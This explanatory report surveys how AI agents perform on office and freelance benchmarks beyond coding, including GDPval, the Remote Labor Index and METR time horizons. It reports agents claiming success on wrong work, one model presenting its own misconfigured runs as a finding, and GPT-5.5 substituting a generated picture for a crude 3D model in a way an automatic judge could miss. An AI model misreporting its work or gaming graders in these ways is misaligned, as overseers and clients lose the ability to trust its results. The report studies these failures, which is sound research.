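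A separate program compared the resulting database with the correct one. It checked whether the agent had met the constraints, found the most economical plan, linked related records and followed the rules.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, such as creating an order for one or two customers or choosing the cheapest vendor. It did much worse on added scenarios with five or more decisions and five or more constraints. At medium difficulty, its plans usually worked but cost more than necessary. In the hardest scenarios, it stopped meeting the constraints. GPT-5 planned at least as well as Claude but made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo, which lowered its scores on all four measures.

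The study had only 20 scenarios in one business system. Ivanov and colleagues say many of the harder allocation problems would challenge a person without a computer's help, but they give no human scores, so the breakdown doesn't show how far the agent was behind an office worker.

### Choosing American vendors by name

One rule told the agent to order only from American vendors. The agent understood the rule but checked it by looking for certain words in each vendor's name. In simplified form, its filter worked like this:

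```python
words = ["American", "Northern", "Catalyst"]
is_american = any(word in vendor.name for word in words)
```

Each vendor's record also contained a country code, so a correct filter needs only one line:

```python
is_american = vendor.country_code == "US"
```

Four invented vendors show what can go wrong:

| Vendor | Country | Filter by name | Filter by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Foam | Canada | Accepts | Rejects |
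| Northern Steel | Norway | Accepts | Rejects |
| Lakeside Timber | United States | Rejects | Accepts |
| Catalyst Fabrics | United States | Accepts | Accepts |

The agent could break the rule by ordering from either of the first two, or pay too much because it had excluded Lakeside Timber. If it ordered from Catalyst Fabrics, the result would be correct by luck. The correct filter is simpler than the one the agent wrote, so a lack of programming skill can't explain the mistake.

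### Mistakes that produce no error message

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the agent's overconfidence to uneven feedback. If the agent misspells a field name in a script, Odoo returns an error and the agent can correct it. But Odoo accepts an order from a Canadian vendor, because the rule against it appears only in the agent's instructions. The script runs without an error, and the agent reports success. The agent reported success in almost every run, whether its solution was the best available, wasteful or wrong.

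The same explanation applies to some of the other failures, in which Odoo accepted the agent's incorrect results. The agent approved a holiday request in separate pieces although the rules required consecutive days. In some purchasing tasks, it looked up the required margins and delivery times but left them out of its plan.

Another case fits less well, because the agent did get feedback but misread it. It had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage, and it assumed that damp boards must have been in a fridge. When it searched for a storage location called "Fridge" and found nothing, it concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. The empty result was a sign that its assumption was wrong, and the boards were in the warehouse with the rest of the stock.

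The researchers also suggest that training on code teaches a model to treat a task as finished once its script runs. They didn't test this, which would require training a model, or try the simpler experiment of making Odoo reject orders that break the rules. The agent could also have checked its own work, for example by listing the country of every vendor it had ordered from. In Surge AI's experiments, training made agents do more of this checking, so a better-trained agent might have noticed its mistake without any change to Odoo.

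### Newer models on similar tasks

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly better at office work than its 2025 predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) estimated that the newer model's work would win more than 85% of direct comparisons with the older model's on a set of professional tasks, although it used more than four times as many tokens.

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, resembles the Odoo experiment more closely. Its tasks cover finance, staffing, sales and support. The agent must follow business rules while working across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran 657 of these tasks and measured the share of objectives that each model completed without breaking a rule. Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.5%.

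OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, lists 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 18.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 17.4% for Fable 5. Fable 5's two scores probably differ so much mainly because Artificial Analysis gives credit for part of a task and Zapier's own leaderboard does not. If each task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets 90% of the requirements on average but completes only 35% of the tasks.

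Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows a similar gap between pass rates and scores. It gives coding agents 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry, with results that can be checked by software or against a fixed standard. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9% and a score of 77.4%, while Opus 5.5 in Claude Code has a pass rate of 43.4% and a score of 71.6%. The best agents therefore seem to complete most of a typical task, but they fully complete fewer than half of the tasks.

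### GDPval: comparison with a professional's work

Many professional tasks have no correct end state to compare with, so *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, used people to judge the results. Its tasks cover 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. There are 1,320 tasks, according to Epoch AI. One task is to draw up a touring band's stage plan, with the position of every microphone and loudspeaker and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. An expert in the field compares two unlabelled results, one from the model and one from a professional, and chooses the better one or calls a tie.

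In the first GDPval results, from 2025, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in nearly half of the tasks, The Decoder reported. In 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval, so these are the latest official scores.

A score of 84.9% means that the model won or tied 84.9% of the comparisons. This measure is generous because it counts ties in the model's favor. If a model and a professional each won 30% of the comparisons and tied the other 40%, the model would score 70%, even though the two were equally good. A win means only that the grader preferred the model's work, which could still contain mistakes.

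Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives newer models the same kind of tasks, along with a shell and web access, and ranks them through blind comparisons with one another. It uses Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, but these gaps are smaller than the margins of error. Opus 5, released in July, had 1730, which implies that Opus 5.5 would win about 69% of comparisons with it. Models have therefore continued to improve at this work, but the ratings don't measure how they compare with professionals.

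GDPval also leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. The Decoder notes that models get one chance at each assignment, with no client asking for changes. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe the tasks as well-defined and relatively self-contained, and conclude that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

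*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

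United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* lists the first results, from 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the later results, from tests in July 2026.

| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 2.1% |
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% |
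| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% |

The Center first reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects tried before US export controls interrupted testing. The later figure corresponds to 38 of all 240 projects.

Better models account for only part of the rise. In July, the models worked in Claude Code or Codex with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and an added tool for operating a mouse and keyboard. A second agent criticised each result before the first submitted it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because its tokens cost more. The table therefore can't show how much better Fable 5 is than GPT-5 under equal conditions.

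GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests use human judges and compare the model's work with a professional's, so most of the gap probably comes from the tasks. GDPval tasks mainly involve documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require 3D models, video or sound. The difference between these two kinds of work is larger than the difference between coding and office work, and a single average for "work outside coding" would obscure it.

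### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares fields by applying the time-horizon method to published scores on nine benchmarks. For programming, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. On OSWorld and WebArena, where an agent operates desktop programs or websites, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, so many were a minute or two.

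Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software. With a doubling time of four months, a 50-fold increase takes log₂(50) × 4, or about 23 months, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only around every 20 months.

These estimates are rough because, for some benchmarks, METR had only one overall score per model and had to assume that success fell with task length at the same rate as on its software tasks. The cause of the gap is also uncertain. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, but horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents could read the pages as text.

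METR's time-horizon page still referred to this comparison in 2026, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Computer-use scores have risen a great deal since the comparison was made. OpenAI reports 78.7% for GPT-5.5 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, while people completed about 72% of the original tasks. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, which gives partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has converted these scores into new time horizons, but an agent that matches people on OSWorld has probably closed much of the gap that METR measured.

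Time horizons don't work for every kind of task. When the Center for AI Safety grouped its freelance projects by how long they had taken people, the models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The models failed at transcribing a piece of music, which can be quick for a professional, but finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR had similarly found that a video's length hardly affected accuracy on questions about it.

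### Why agents do worse outside coding

One possible reason is that models have had less training on other work. Surge AI's office training raised scores on several benchmarks of tool use and customer service. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra received "targeted training for professional environments", and Astra's AutomationBench score was more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra also scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4, up from 37.3%, so some of the gain on office work may have come from general improvement in the model.

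Models may also be harder to train for some kinds of work, such as producing floor plans, which need an architect's review. METR points out that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them with reinforcement learning.

A lack of feedback during the work better explains the Odoo mistakes, where the agent knew enough to write the correct filter. The Remote Labor Index offers some support from a different setting. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own results, so it had the critic open the files, take screenshots and compare them with the brief, and the worker then revised the files. The Center says this improved the results but doesn't give scores with and without the critic. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that a better harness, more task context and more reasoning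 all raised scores.

Feedback helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work from their own organisation, Epoch AI, including a pilot experiment on other language models. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models instead of raising the limit.

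The choice of measure can make the gap look larger or smaller. The Epoch AI test had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or returned every piece of work.

Coding scores usually depend on passing tests, which is a more lenient standard than satisfying a client. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed their tests, so comparing coding test results with a client's verdict on a floor plan exaggerates the gap between the two kinds of work. The gap remains when coding is graded more strictly. FrontierCode grades changes by whether a project's maintainers would merge them, and Fable 5 scored 53.5% on its main set in OpenAI's comparison, compared with 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. The tasks may differ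 in difficulty, so these scores can't show how much of the gap is due to measurement, but they suggest that measurement doesn't explain all of it.

Automatic grading can also make results outside coding look too good. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened each result in the appropriate program, and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. On newer ones, it was far too generous:

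| Model | Human judges | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but one project shows how it could misjudge individual results. GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this, and agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

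If developers used this judge to reward models in training, the models could learn to fake pictures. Poor measurement would then be one cause of poor training, so the two explanations would be hard to separate.

### Progress on qualities that are hard to check

Some evidence suggests that models are improving even at work that software can't check, which makes slow progress outside coding harder to explain. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of how well AI performed on over 6,000 workplace tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few kinds of work. The study covered only tasks that a model can do in text, so it doesn't apply to video or 3D design.

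Epoch AI's test also understates progress in one respect. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Models will keep failing a test that drops each task once a model can do it. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on the remaining tasks.

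Claude Opus 5.5 made Willison's strategy game more enjoyable in 12 hours of playtesting. This is one user's experience, and no program can score enjoyment. Playtesting still gave the agent some indirect feedback, since it could see whether a match was one-sided or a new feature worked. In a September talk, Willison had still used the weak games of earlier models to reassure people that designing something fun was a human skill.

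In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reports asking Fable 5.2 for something impressive to show his readers, with no further guidance. The model produced a video with a twist ending that he considered comparable to a human expert's work. But he found that it fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also found its weaknesses harder to describe than before, because they were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.
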